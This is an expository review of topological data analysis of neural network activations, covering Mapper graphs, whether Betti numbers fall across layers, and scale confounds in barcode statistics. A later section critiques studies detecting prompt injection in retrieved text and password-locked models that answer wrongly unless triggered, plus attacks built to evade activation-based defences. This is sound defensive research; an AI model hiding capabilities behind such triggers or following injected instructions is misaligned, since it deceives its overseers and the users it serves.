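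The rule is less helpful for noisy activations. On the noisy circle in 50 dimensions, where nearest neighbours are about 2 apart, the rule would make δ larger than 2, but the theorem allows at most 0.25. Carrière and colleagues describe sensitivity to noise and outliers as an important drawback of Mapper. For a noisy two-dimensional image of a crater, they removed isolated points before building the graph.

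They also estimate which features are reliable by resampling the data 100 times with replacement and comparing each new graph with the original. They use this to compute 85 per cent confidence regions, but have not proved that the method is valid for Mapper. Their alternative method is proven valid, but it gives very wide regions even for 10 million points on a Klein bottle. In measurements from 145 patients in a diabetes study, two branches of the graph were significant at the 85 per cent level. In 72 photographs of a rotating toy duck, with 16,384 coordinates each, the graph showed the expected loop but the test could not confirm it. A small set of activations with many coordinates could have the same problem, so failing this test is weak evidence against a loop.

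### Measuring instability

*A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to test whether Mapper assigns the same points to the same clusters when the sample changes. The measure doesn't require the points to lie on a smooth shape. The analyst divides the data into k equal parts and leaves out each part in turn. With 1,000 points and k = 10, this gives ten subsamples of 900 points, and any two share 800.

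The analyst builds a graph from each subsample with the same settings. For each pair of graphs, the algorithm matches the clusters within each interval so that as few shared points as possible change cluster. If 40 of the 800 shared points still change cluster, the distance between the graphs is 0.05. The instability is the average distance over all pairs of subsamples, and it lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the comparison with the Reeb graph, this measure takes the size of clusters into account, so a change that affects three points has little effect on it.

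Belchí and colleagues tested the measure on 5,000 noisy points from two concentric circles, using 17 intervals and 35 per cent overlap. At thresholds of 0.06 to 0.09, instability fell as small false components disappeared, and both circles remained visible. Instability rose sharply above 0.1, when the inner circle began to lose detail. It rose sharply again around 0.32, when the inner circle disappeared from the graph, and around 0.45, when the two circles gradually merged.

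They then varied the number of intervals from 2 to 22 and the overlap from 2.5 to 50 per cent, using 1,000 points. Instability was again high where the structure of the graph changed. When the number of intervals was odd, one diagonal band of high instability, between 7 and 13 intervals, separated graphs in which the inner circle was a cluster from graphs in which it was a loop. Instability was also high at small overlaps because the outer circle broke up differently in each subsample.

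Belchí and colleagues suggest using settings at a local minimum of instability, where small changes in either direction make the graph less stable. They also recommend looking at the whole range of settings, since the graphs on either side of a band of unstable settings can both be stable but different. If a more complex graph is only slightly less stable than a simpler one, they take this as a sign that the extra structure is in the data.

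Low instability doesn't show that a feature is real. A single interval that always gives one cluster has an instability of 0, whatever the data. A large sample can also make a misleading graph very stable. In another of their experiments, they clustered each interval of a Gaussian cloud with a method that always makes two clusters. Instability fell as the sample grew from 200 to 51,200 points, although a Gaussian has no natural division into two clusters. Their main theorem is that instability approaches 0 in large samples under fairly general conditions, one of which is that each interval has a single best clustering.

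### Searching for a lens

Trying many lenses makes it easy to find an impressive graph by chance. Loughrey and colleagues used gene measurements from 1,027 women with breast cancer to look for groups with unusually high survival. For each of three types of lens, their program built graphs with 1,000 random lenses and found at least one graph with such a group. The reported groups contained 51, 21 and 49 patients. A graph they had built by hand showed a group of 3 patients, none of whom appeared in the program's groups.

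If each random lens had a 1 in 200 chance of producing such a group, the probability that 1,000 lenses would produce at least one is over 99 per cent. The relevant test is to shuffle the survival times among the patients, run 1,000 lenses again, and compare the best result with the original one. Loughrey and colleagues leave overfitting to future work and plan to look for the groups in a second set of patients.

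### Mapper graphs of image classifiers

*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive program for exploring activations with Mapper and applies it to the image classifiers InceptionV1 and ResNet and to the BERT family of language models, which are small and old by current standards. The program uses the norm of the activation as the lens and clusters with DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. A user can select a node to see images that represent its activations.

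Rathore and colleagues report branches and loops along which the activations change gradually, and branches where activations from different classes, such as deer and horses, separate. They suggest using such branches to find classes that a network confuses and to choose additional training images. With a machine-learning expert, they also found groups in BERT's layers that share grammar or meaning, which they present as an aid to forming hypotheses. They argue that the graph preserves neighbourhoods better than a t-SNE or UMAP drawing because the clustering takes place in the full activation space. But a poor choice of lens or threshold can still distort the graph.

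Purvine, Brown and colleagues extend this work in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2023), using a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. A convolutional network computes a separate vector for each position in an image. For each layer, they build graphs from the vectors at one random position per image, at all positions, and at the one or five positions that draw most on the foreground or background.

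In the last convolutional layer, low-norm activations from many classes form a central region, and branches with higher norms each contain mostly one class. The classes are less separated in earlier layers. Random and complete sampling give similar patterns. When activations are sampled from foreground positions, the separation is already clear one layer before the last. The same is true for background positions, and Purvine and colleagues infer from this that the background probably helps to separate classes. However, an activation in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so one from a background position may also contain information about the object.

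According to the appendix by Purvine and colleagues, all the graphs use 40 intervals, 25 per cent overlap and a minimum of 5 points in a DBSCAN neighbourhood. The distance threshold varies with the layer and the type of sampling. In layer 15, where foreground positions appear to separate the classes earlier, it is 8.50 for one foreground position per image, 4.22 for random positions and 2.50 for all positions. Adjusting the threshold is reasonable because the clouds have different densities, but it means the comparison can't show whether the positions or the threshold caused the earlier branches.

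They also added noise to the images while keeping the thresholds fixed. The graphs barely changed at a noise level of 0.1, and classes became harder to distinguish at higher levels, though graphs from five foreground positions still branched clearly at 0.3. These results show how the network and the graph together respond to noisy images, but not whether the branches would remain with a different number of intervals or a different threshold.

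Purvine and colleagues measure the separation by each node's purity, defined as 1 divided by the number of classes in the node. Average purity rises with depth but stays below 0.6 for every class. The measure ignores proportions, so a node with 999 deer points and one horse point has a purity of 1/2, the same as a node split evenly between the two. Purity also depends on node size. With random labels from ten equally common classes, the expected purity is about 0.25 for a node of 5 points and 0.10 for a node of 50. Smaller nodes in deep layers would therefore raise purity even if the classes were no better separated. Shuffling the labels while keeping the graph fixed would show how much of the rise comes from node size.

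The norm lens alone can also produce a centre with branches, as in the Gaussian example. That example can't explain why each branch contains mostly one class, but a simpler measurement could show the same separation. It would count how often an activation's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, at low and at high norms.

The CIFAR-10 graphs come from a single trained network. Purvine and colleagues' evidence that the results don't depend on the training run comes from persistent homology. They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks from different random starting points, took the highest-norm activation for each of 1,000 test images, and measured distances between the persistence diagrams of different layers. The distances within one network had a correlation of about 0.91 with the corresponding distances between two networks.

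They conclude that the structures behind the Mapper graphs are independent of the training run. The persistent homology is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it used different images and positions from the Mapper graphs, and similar distances between layers do not imply the same branches within a layer. The distance also failed a sensitivity test, in which they removed principal components from a layer and checked when the change exceeded the usual difference between training runs, and the result depended heavily on the layer. A direct test would compare Mapper graphs from several of the 100 networks.

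In a further test on 13,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, the Mapper graphs for the last layers of ResNet-18, AlexNet and two versions of Inception had similar branches. The branches are therefore not specific to one network or dataset, although every graph was built with the same method.

### Language models and perturbation

More recent work applies Mapper to language models. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) cites two examples. *TopoBERT* (2023) covers word representations in fine-tuned models. In *Explainable Mapper* (2025), Yan, Sevastjanova and co-workers use perturbation-based agents to explain and verify what they find in embedding spaces.

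Perturbation can test the interpretation of a node. Suppose someone describes a node as containing past-tense verbs. Changing a verb's tense should move its activation out of the node, while changing an unrelated word should usually leave it inside. If both changes have the same effect, the description is probably wrong. But even a correct description is weak evidence that the node's edges are stable. The past-tense verbs could form a real group even if the branch connecting them to other verbs appears at only one threshold.

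### Mapper for browsing and Mapper as evidence

A Mapper graph used for browsing activations only has to be useful. If a researcher uses it to find a group of mislabelled images and confirms the error by looking at them, it doesn't matter that another lens would have hidden the group. Using TopoAct to form hypotheses is this kind of browsing. A fair test is whether people find more errors or form better hypotheses with the graph than with a list of nearest neighbours or a UMAP plot in the same amount of time.

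Claiming that the activations themselves branch or form a loop requires more evidence, because the settings alone can produce both. The following checks cover the main risks:

1. Choose the lens, the distance and the rule for setting the threshold before looking at the graph. If this isn't possible, report how many combinations were tried.
2. Repeat the analysis with, for example, 20, 30, 40 and 60 intervals, overlaps of 20 to 45 per cent, and thresholds a quarter lower and higher. Identify the branch or loop by the inputs in it, since the layout of a drawing can change even when the graph does not. Also report how many points the clustering method discards as outliers.
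3. Measure instability on subsamples of whole prompts or images, then look for the same feature in new inputs. A claim about an architecture also needs networks from several training runs.
4. Check the feature without the graph. The ends of two branches should be further apart in the full activation space than points within each branch, and a loop should also appear in persistent homology with the same inputs in the same order.
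5. Run the complete procedure, including any search for settings, on null data that lack the feature, and count how often an equally large branch or loop appears. For claims about classes, shuffle the labels as well.

If a branch contains largely the same inputs in 40 of 48 combinations of settings and rarely appears in the null data, it is good evidence that the activations branch. A branch that appears in only 5 of the 48 may still contain interesting inputs, but it isn't evidence about the shape of the layer.

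## Do Betti numbers really fall from layer to layer?

The best-known topological claim about activations comes from Naitzat and colleagues, who concluded that neural networks work by simplifying the topology of their data, so that the Betti numbers of each class fall from layer to layer. Later papers repeat this as an established result. For example, *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) cites the study as demonstrating that deep networks tend to simplify topology layer by layer. A 2025 re-analysis reproduced the fast fall in Betti numbers but concluded that the true topology changes much more gradually.

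### The original experiments

Naitzat and colleagues made three synthetic datasets with known Betti numbers. Each has two classes, arranged so that any boundary between them must have a complicated shape.

| Dataset | Class that they tracked | Betti numbers of the class | Neighbours k |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs, one in each hole of a larger disc | β0 = 9 | 14 |
| D-II | Nine solid tori, each linked with a torus of the other class | β0 = 9, β1 = 9 | 35 |
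| D-III | Nine spheres, each between a larger sphere and a ball of the other class | β0 = 9, β2 = 9 | 35 |

They trained networks with four to ten layers until the networks classified every training point correctly and had an error of about 0.01 per cent on new points. For each architecture they trained at least 30 networks from different random starting weights, for a total of more than 10,000 experiments. They also compared three activation functions, which are the nonlinear functions applied in each layer. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, leaky ReLU multiplies them by 0.2, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

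Betti numbers fell in all three datasets, fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. The loops of the linked tori lasted longest. In a small ReLU network trained to recognise five discs in a square, the discs formed five components in layer 2, four in layers 3 to 5, two in layer 6 and one in layers 7 and 8. In shallower networks, most of the fall happened in the last layers. Naitzat and colleagues say that the first layers mainly change geometry (distances and proportions) and that most of the topological change comes later.

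Betti numbers also fell from layer to layer on four real datasets: handwritten digits, radio signals from stars, banknotes and faults in electric motors. They again fell faster with ReLU than with tanh. For the banknotes, β0 reached 1 with ReLU but stopped at 2 with tanh.

### What the neighbour graph counts

Naitzat and colleagues measure the distance between two points as the number of edges on the shortest path between them in the nearest-neighbour graph, regardless of how long each edge is. They chose this distance because layers stretch some regions and shrink others, and because Euclidean distances are hard to compare between layers of different widths.

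They chose the number of neighbours k so that the input data had the correct number of components at scale 1. With k fixed, they chose a scale that also gave the correct numbers of loops and voids. If a range of values worked, they took one near the middle. The resulting scale was 2.5 for all three datasets. They then used the same k and scale in every layer, so they didn't have to compute full barcodes for thousands of networks. But settings that give the correct Betti numbers for the input are not guaranteed to do so in later layers, where the points have a different arrangement and density.

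Since distances are whole numbers of steps, a scale of 2.5 joins points that are at most two steps apart. The number of components is therefore the number of separate pieces of the graph. Two pieces become one if even one point in either piece has a point from the other among its k nearest neighbours.

This can happen without any change in topology. Suppose two line segments of length 1 lie end to end with a gap of 0.5 between them, and each has points every 0.01. With k = 14, every point's nearest neighbours lie on its own segment, so the graph has two components. If a layer shrinks the gap to 0.1 without changing the segments, the 14 nearest neighbours of the point at each edge of the gap include points on the other segment, so the graph has one component. The segments are still separate, and the layer has not mapped any two points to the same place.

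The graph can also split a connected shape. If a layer pulls the points of one disc into several tight clumps of at least 15 points each, each point's 14 nearest neighbours may all lie in its own clump, leaving no edges between clumps. Naitzat and colleagues report that tanh networks occasionally increased the Betti numbers, citing curves of β0 for the nine discs. A continuous map can't break a connected set into pieces, so those increases must be measurement errors.

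### Why an exact tanh layer cannot merge two discs

A tanh layer applies an affine map (multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a bias vector), then applies tanh to each coordinate. Tanh is strictly increasing, so it is injective, meaning that it never sends two different points to the same place. If the affine map is also injective, so is the whole layer. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, a continuous injective map has a continuous inverse, so the layer may bend and stretch the set, but all the set's Betti numbers stay the same.

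The main networks for the nine discs have two input coordinates, hidden layers of 15 neurons, and two outputs. The weight matrices between hidden layers are square, so they are injective unless they are singular, which is rare. The first layer, from 2 coordinates to 15, is normally injective too. In exact arithmetic, the discs should therefore remain nine components through all the hidden layers of a tanh network. Only the last step, from 15 coordinates to 2, has to discard dimensions.

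Naitzat and colleagues acknowledge that exact tanh cannot change topology, and attribute the observed fall to rounding. A computer rounds tanh to exactly 1 when its input exceeds about 19 in double precision, or about 3.5 in the 16-bit format they mention. Rounding could merge two discs only if a point from each ended up with the same values in all 15 coordinates. Counting exact duplicates among the activations would test this explanation.

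Rounding is a much less plausible explanation for leaky ReLU networks. Leaky ReLU is also continuous and strictly increasing, so it preserves topology for the same reason as tanh, but it has no flat part where large inputs round to the same number. The measured β0 of the nine discs still fell clearly in leaky ReLU networks with the same widths. Unless some weight matrices were singular, nearly all of that fall across the hidden layers must come from changes in geometry that alter the neighbour graph without changing the underlying topology.

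The handwritten digits show the same problem. Naitzat and colleagues reduced the images to 50 principal components and trained networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer to separate zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of β0, β1 and β2 for the zeros at selected layers.

| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
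| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU and ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fall is sharp at scale 1.5, irregular at 2.5 and absent at 3.5. If distances are again whole numbers of steps, as these scales suggest, β0 is the same at all three scales. The total at 3.5 is 1, so the zeros form a single component from the start, and the other 524 features at scale 1.5 are loops and voids that have filled in by scale 3.5. On this reading, the digits had no separate pieces to merge, and only the number of short-lived holes in the graph fell.

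In the leaky ReLU network, the total falls from 340 in layer 1 to 1 in layer 8, although every matrix between those layers is ten by ten and an injective map cannot remove real holes.

ReLU can change topology because it sends every negative number to 0. If the affine map makes all coordinates of two discs negative, ReLU sends both discs to the origin. For ReLU networks, the question is therefore how much of the measured fall in Betti numbers comes from such merging.

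### Finding the points that a network glues together

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, answers this question by finding the input points that a layer sends to exactly the same place. The method treats each set of such points as a single point, then computes the homology of the resulting space, called a quotient space. It doesn't measure distances between activations.

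The method relies on a property of ReLU networks. For any input, each neuron is either active (above zero) or inactive. The inputs that share the same pattern of active neurons in every layer up to a given one form a convex polyhedron, and on that polyhedron the network up to that layer is a single affine map. Two inputs can therefore end up at the same place for only two reasons:

- They lie in the same polyhedron, and the affine map there flattens at least one direction of the data.
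- They lie in different polyhedra whose images overlap.

Beshkov finds overlaps with linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the affine maps on polyhedra P₁ and P₂, and let P₂ consist of the points x with A₂x ≤ b₂. For a data point p in P₁, the program looks for an x such that

$$A_2x\le b_2,\qquad \Phi_2(x)=\Phi_1(p).$$

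If there is a solution, the network glues p to a point of P₂.

A small ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the data are the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. For p = −1.5, the program looks for a non-negative x with the same output, 1.5, and finds x = 1.5. The network folds one interval onto the other, so β0 really falls from 2 to 1. In the shrinking-gap example, the same search finds no solution between the two segments, and β0 correctly stays at 2.

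After finding the overlaps, Beshkov sets the distance between glued inputs to zero, recalculates the shortest paths through the data, and applies persistent homology. The result no longer depends on how a layer stretches its activations, though it still depends on the distance and scale used for the inputs.

He first tested the method on curves that small networks had learned to draw in the plane, using 500 points per curve. In one example, the ends of the curve came close without meeting. Ordinary persistent homology showed a loop, while quotient homology correctly showed none. Quotient homology usually did better in the other examples too, but it missed at least one real hole.

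### The slower fall

Beshkov then repeated the experiments on the discs, tori and spheres. He trained 30 ReLU networks per dataset, each with nine layers of 15 neurons, to more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. The training sets had 7,800, 7,500 and 8,000 points. Two of these were much smaller than the originals, so he repeated the original procedure for choosing the neighbour counts, which gave k = 14 for the discs and 19 for the tori and spheres. He kept the scale at 2.5 and removed misclassified points, 7.5 on average.

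With the neighbour graph, he obtained the same fast fall as Naitzat and colleagues. With quotient homology, components, loops and voids disappeared more slowly in all three datasets. He shows this as average curves rather than a table of values, so the direction of the difference is clear but its exact size at each layer is not.

Some of the method's errors would make Betti numbers appear to fall more slowly even if the original measurements were right. Beshkov searches only polyhedra that contain at least one data point, so he can miss gluing elsewhere on the shape. To save time, he also skips pairs further apart than a threshold, which he set more cautiously here than in his other experiments. Each missed overlap can mean that he still counts a component or hole that the network has removed. The linear program may also cause the opposite error by finding a point that lies in the right polyhedron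 but outside the data's shape. Beshkov discusses both types of error but doesn't establish how large they are in these experiments.

The theorem behind the method lets Beshkov ignore flattening within a polyhedron if the part of the data's shape inside each polyhedron is convex. This condition fails when a polyhedron contains parts of two separate discs. He therefore checked how often the affine maps flatten the data and found that they rarely do, so the failure probably matters little here. It could matter more in networks with narrow layers.

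Applying the method to large models would be much harder. The number of linear programs can grow with the square of the number of points, and describing the polyhedra takes an enormous amount of computation when inputs have many coordinates. An analyst must also know or estimate the topology of the input, which Naitzat and colleagues consider nearly impossible for a set such as all cat images. The theory covers convolutional and residual ReLU networks in principle, but not standard transformers, because attention is not affine on polyhedra.

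### What is an artifact and what survives

The measured fall is reproducible and reflects a real change in the activations. Parts of a class that start far apart move close together, relative to the spacing of points within each part. This happens sooner in ReLU networks than in tanh networks. A researcher could report both facts as changes in geometry.

A measured Betti number can fall without a component or hole disappearing. In the hidden layers of constant-width leaky ReLU networks, practically the whole fall is an artifact of this kind unless a weight matrix is singular. The same holds for tanh networks unless rounding makes activations coincide exactly. In ReLU networks some of the fall is genuine, but on Beshkov's evidence the genuine fall comes later than the neighbour graph indicates. This is closer to the original paper's remark that early layers mainly change geometry than to the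 common summary that Betti numbers drop at once.

Measured Betti numbers fall quickly with both ReLU and leaky ReLU, but leaky ReLU can't change topology between layers of equal width unless the weight matrix is singular. The speed of the fall is therefore poor evidence about the ability to glue points together. This weakens Naitzat and colleagues' argument that ReLU outperforms tanh because it can change topology.

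High accuracy doesn't show that the topology became simple either. As Beshkov notes, citing earlier work, a linear classifier only needs the two classes to be on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A class could still consist of nine separate discs, as long as they were all on the same side. With long training, the activations of a class often gather near their average, but even then they may remain distinct points.

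Leaky ReLU networks of constant width would make a good control for future studies. If the weight matrices between hidden layers are injective, the true Betti numbers are known to stay constant across those layers, so any fall measured there is due to error in the method.

### Later studies and larger networks

*Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance* (Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik, 2021) uses persistence landscapes instead of Betti numbers to summarize each layer, and reports that topological complexity often increases with training and doesn't decrease with each layer. This doesn't directly refute the earlier measurements, because short bars affect landscapes much less than they affect Betti numbers. A layer could lose hundreds of short-lived loops while its longest bar grows. But a general claim that networks simplify topology should hold under both summaries.

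In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the original method to networks that compute their activations by repeatedly reducing prediction errors between neighbouring layers. They used the nine discs, k = 14 and scale 2.5, and compared these networks, which had eight hidden layers, with ordinary ones of the same size and accuracy. The number of components fell in both types, but on average 3.6 layers later in the predictive coding networks. The fall came later in these networks for every architecture and activation function tested, which is good evidence that the two types arrange their activations differently.

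The comparison is much weaker evidence about topology, because it uses the same neighbour graph and fixed scale and doesn't address Beshkov's re-analysis. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a steady decline in networks with alternating wide and narrow layers indicates genuine simplification, but a series of injective layers that each bring the discs a little closer together would give the same decline. Their summary also leaves out any increase in the Betti numbers. Leaving out increases is mathematically reasonable for β0, which cannot rise, but it discards the clearest sign that the measurement is failing.

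They also studied handwritten digits, this time using Euclidean distances divided by the largest distance in each layer. They examined scales from 0.1 to 0.9 and focused on 0.2 and 0.3, because the points were too fragmented at smaller scales and quickly became connected at larger ones. The decline they report for the digits therefore depends on scales they chose after seeing the results.

Evidence from transformers gives little support for a general fall in Betti numbers. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) found Betti curves of much the same shape at every depth, with β2 close to zero throughout. The main change was that points became more connected during training. *Hidden Holes* (2024) reports that transformer language models stay topologically simple throughout training, while LSTMs, an older type of model that processes text one token at a time, develop complex topology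 in their hidden states. If transformers have few holes to begin with, later layers have little to remove. However, a low count in a wide layer may also mean that noise has hidden the holes.

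## When a topological difference is a difference of scale or variance

The neighbour graphs in the layer studies could lose components even when the layer had only moved points closer together. Comparisons between two conditions have a related problem, because several popular barcode statistics change when one set of activations is larger or more spread out than the other, even if both have the same shape.

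### H0 bars and the minimum spanning tree

As with the tokens of a single prompt, the finite H0 deaths in any Vietoris–Rips filtration are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. To see why, go through all pairs of points from the shortest distance to the longest. If the two points of a pair are already in the same component, joining them changes nothing in H0. If they are in different components, the components merge and one bar ends at that distance. Keeping only the segments that cause a merger is Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to build the minimum spanning tree. For n distinct points, therefore,

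$$\text{mean H0 death}=\frac{\text{total length of the tree}}{n-1}.$$

If all distances double, so does this mean, with no change of shape.

The mean H0 death also depends on how many directions share the variance. For 4,096 points drawn from a Gaussian with a total variance of 1, it is about 0.035 when two directions share the variance equally and about 1.4 when 4,096 directions do, because the points are nearly equidistant in the second case. Neither cloud has any loops or clusters beyond those that arise by chance. A difference in mean H0 death is therefore evidence that the points are spaced differently, which can have several causes.

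### Six language models under attack

Mean H0 death is the leading feature in Fay and colleagues' study, the largest comparison of this kind on language models. Their main data come from TaskTracker, a test set whose inputs each combine a user's request with a retrieved block of text. In "poisoned" inputs, the block also contains a hidden instruction. They tested six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and drew the subsamples described earlier from five layers of each.

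Each barcode had 41 statistics, and removing strongly correlated ones left between 4 and 9 per layer in Mistral 7B. A logistic regression on the remaining statistics separated clean from poisoned subsamples perfectly in all six models. Mean H0 death contributed most to the separation in Mistral, and the number of loops was also important.

Fay and colleagues call the pattern topological compression. Poisoned activations have later H0 deaths and fewer loops, and those loops form later and last longer. The name can mislead because the poisoned points lie further apart, and only the number of features shrinks. The later H0 deaths appear in all six models. The drop in loops is clear in five, although it reverses in the last layer of Phi-3 mini. The largest model shows no consistent change in the number of loops.

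They acknowledge that linear methods also separate the two conditions, but consider barcodes complementary because they describe how the activations are arranged relative to each other. Barcodes also do not depend on a model's coordinate system, so researchers can compare them between models. The average distance between points has both of these advantages too.

### How much a larger scale explains

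If the poisoned cloud were the clean cloud enlarged by a factor c, every birth, death and persistence would be c times as large. The increase in mean persistence divided by the increase in mean birth would equal the ratio of mean persistence to mean birth in the clean cloud. The table applies this check to the differences that Fay and colleagues report for two late layers of three models.

| Model and layer | Increase in mean birth | Increase in mean persistence | Second divided by first | Change in number of loops |
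|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 24 | 0.99 | 0.032 | 3.3% | −80 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 32 | 18.3 | 0.59 | 3.2% | −192 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 24 | 0.57 | 0.012 | 2.1% | −154 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 32 | 14.7 | 0.32 | 2.2% | −166 |
| Phi-3 mini, layer 24 | 6.2 | 0.14 | 2.3% | −117 |
| Phi-3 mini, layer 32 | 1.0 | 0.041 | 4.1% | +136 |

Ratios of 2 to 4 per cent are about what an enlargement would produce. In a smaller test on layer 16 of Mistral, loops in the clean data had a median birth of 69.4 and a median death of 71.6, a difference of about 3 per cent. The longer persistence of poisoned loops may therefore be the same finding as their later birth.

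An enlargement can't explain the missing loops, because it leaves their number unchanged. It leaves persistent entropy unchanged too, and this is lower for poisoned inputs in most layers. But the fall in entropy may follow from the fall in the number of loops. For example, if the number fell from 830 to 664 and the lengths stayed equally uneven, the entropy would fall by ln(830/664), or about 0.22. In layer 32 of Mistral, the poisoned clouds have 166 fewer loops and an entropy that is lower by 0.22. (The counts of 830 and 664 are only illustrative.)

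The whole pattern may thus be a larger spread and fewer loops. Most loops in such a cloud are short-lived, so having fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean that the large-scale shape is simpler. Their number can fall because the variance is spread over fewer directions, or because many points lie in tight clusters.

Fay and colleagues measured something close to the first possibility. For each activation, they took the vector by which the retrieved text had changed it, found that vector's 30 nearest neighbours, and calculated how evenly the neighbours' variance was spread over directions. In early layers, the variance was more evenly spread for clean inputs than for inputs with attacks. In middle layers, the reverse was often true, especially for attacks that the model carried out or ignored. A loss of directions therefore doesn't seem like a good explanation for the missing loops in middle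 layers, although a measurement on neighbourhoods of 30 vectors is weak evidence about the whole cloud. Fay and colleagues chose 30 because it gave the largest difference between conditions, so the effect size is probably somewhat inflated.

A mixture of responses could explain the larger spread. The poisoned set contains attacks that the model carried out, refused or ignored, and activations differ between these three groups. The total variance of a mixture is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' means, so the poisoned cloud could be wider even if none of the groups were. Computing the barcodes for each group separately would test this.

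A simpler measurement in the study also shows a larger spread for poisoned inputs: the average cosine distance between their change vectors is usually higher in deeper layers. To check that this was not a sampling effect, Fay and colleagues compared clean inputs with other clean inputs, and poisoned with poisoned, using both cosine distance and the neighbourhood measure. The subsample tests described earlier measured how much barcode summaries vary within each condition. But Fay and colleagues did not rescale the full activation clouds to a common size before computing barcodes.

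### Sets of activations and single activations

Fay and colleagues compare their barcode classifier with three linear methods trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations. In layer 1 of Mistral, linear discriminant analysis reaches 99.5 per cent accuracy, a support vector machine about 89 per cent and logistic regression 87 per cent. All three reach at least 99.5 per cent from layer 8 onwards. The barcode classifier reaches 100 per cent in every layer, and Fay and colleagues conclude that it generally does better than the linear methods, particularly in early layers.

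The barcode classifier has a much easier task than the linear methods, because it receives 4,096 activations from the same condition while they classify one activation at a time. Suppose both conditions are Gaussian, ten directions share the variance equally, and the poisoned variance is 10 per cent larger in each. The best possible classifier that uses only the spread would label a single activation correctly about 54 per cent of the time. The average squared distance from the centre over 4,096 activations has a standard error of about 0.7 per cent, so a 10 per cent difference is about 14 standard errors. A threshold on this average would classify practically every subsample correctly, although the two clouds have the same shape.

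Another reason the linear methods are the wrong baseline is that they can use a shift of the whole poisoned cloud in one direction. Such a shift doesn't change the distances within the cloud, so it doesn't affect the barcode. The linear methods' success therefore neither explains nor undermines the topological result. A fairer baseline would give the same logistic regression the mean pairwise distance and total variance of each subsample.

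An appendix to the paper describes the subsamples as independent, although the same activations can enter both training and test subsamples. To estimate how much this matters, suppose we randomly split 62,000 activations from a single condition into two equal pools and try to identify which pool a subsample came from. The pools differ slightly by chance, and that difference carries over to every subsample. The expected accuracy is about 61 per cent with one statistic that behaves like an average and about 78 per cent with eight independent such statistics, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

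Overlap alone is therefore unlikely to produce perfect accuracy, and the two conditions almost certainly differ in spread. But perfect accuracy is a poor measure of how large that difference is or how well the classifier would work on new kinds of prompts. In layers 16 and 32 of Mistral, Fay and colleagues obtained it with just 30 subsamples of 100 activations per condition, so the task can hardly show that one set of features is better than another.

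### Controls on neurons and other attacks

The study does control for scale in its neuron-level analysis, which plots each neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in the next. Fay and colleagues standardised the values to mean 0 and variance 1, and the total persistence of the loops still differed between clean and poisoned prompts. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, which breaks the link between the two layers. They conclude that the difference depends on specific connections between neurons.

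The correlation between the two layers is a simpler possible explanation. If the standardised points followed a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation ρ, their typical spacing would be proportional to (1 − ρ²)^(1/4), because a higher correlation packs the same number of points into a narrower band. A fall in ρ from 0.95 to 0.90 would lengthen the bars by about 18 per cent. Shuffling removes the correlation in both conditions, so it would also remove this difference. Real activations are not Gaussian, but plotting ρ for each pair of layers would show how much of the effect it explains.

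The results for a second attack are less consistent than the study's summary suggests. For this attack, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to give wrong answers to certain questions unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama, loops form later when the model is locked, as expected from the compression pattern. In Mistral, they form later in layers 1 and 8 but earlier in layers 16, 24 and 32. The difference in the number of loops is more consistent, with fewer in the locked condition in nine of the ten combinations of model and layer. Since this number doesn't depend on scale, it is the best sign in these data that the conditions differ in more than size.

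The smaller test mentioned earlier used attacks from a public competition, some designed to evade a defence based on activations. Fay and colleagues found 12 loops in the clean data and 4 in the attacks, and took this as evidence that the pattern is robust. But the clean data had 64 H0 bars and the attacks had 50, so the two clouds had different numbers of distinct points, which alone affects the number of loops.

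The mean H0 death, the leading feature in the main experiment, moved the other way, falling from 55.4 in the clean data to 51.7 in the attacks. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack activations that lie very close together, and point out that the median rose from 56.1 to 58.9. The clean examples came from a language model and the attacks came from contestants, so differences between the clouds may reflect writing style as well as the presence of an attack.

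### Tracking activations during fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, use nearly the same pipeline to follow models through fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on responses that human raters preferred for being helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. At each checkpoint they recorded last-token activations for the same prompts, 250 in each category. They then measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between each checkpoint's H1 diagram and the previous one's, and called this the topological velocity.

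They averaged the 64 summaries from each cloud and treated the average as one observation because the subsamples overlap. They also showed that wrongly treating the subsamples as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05.

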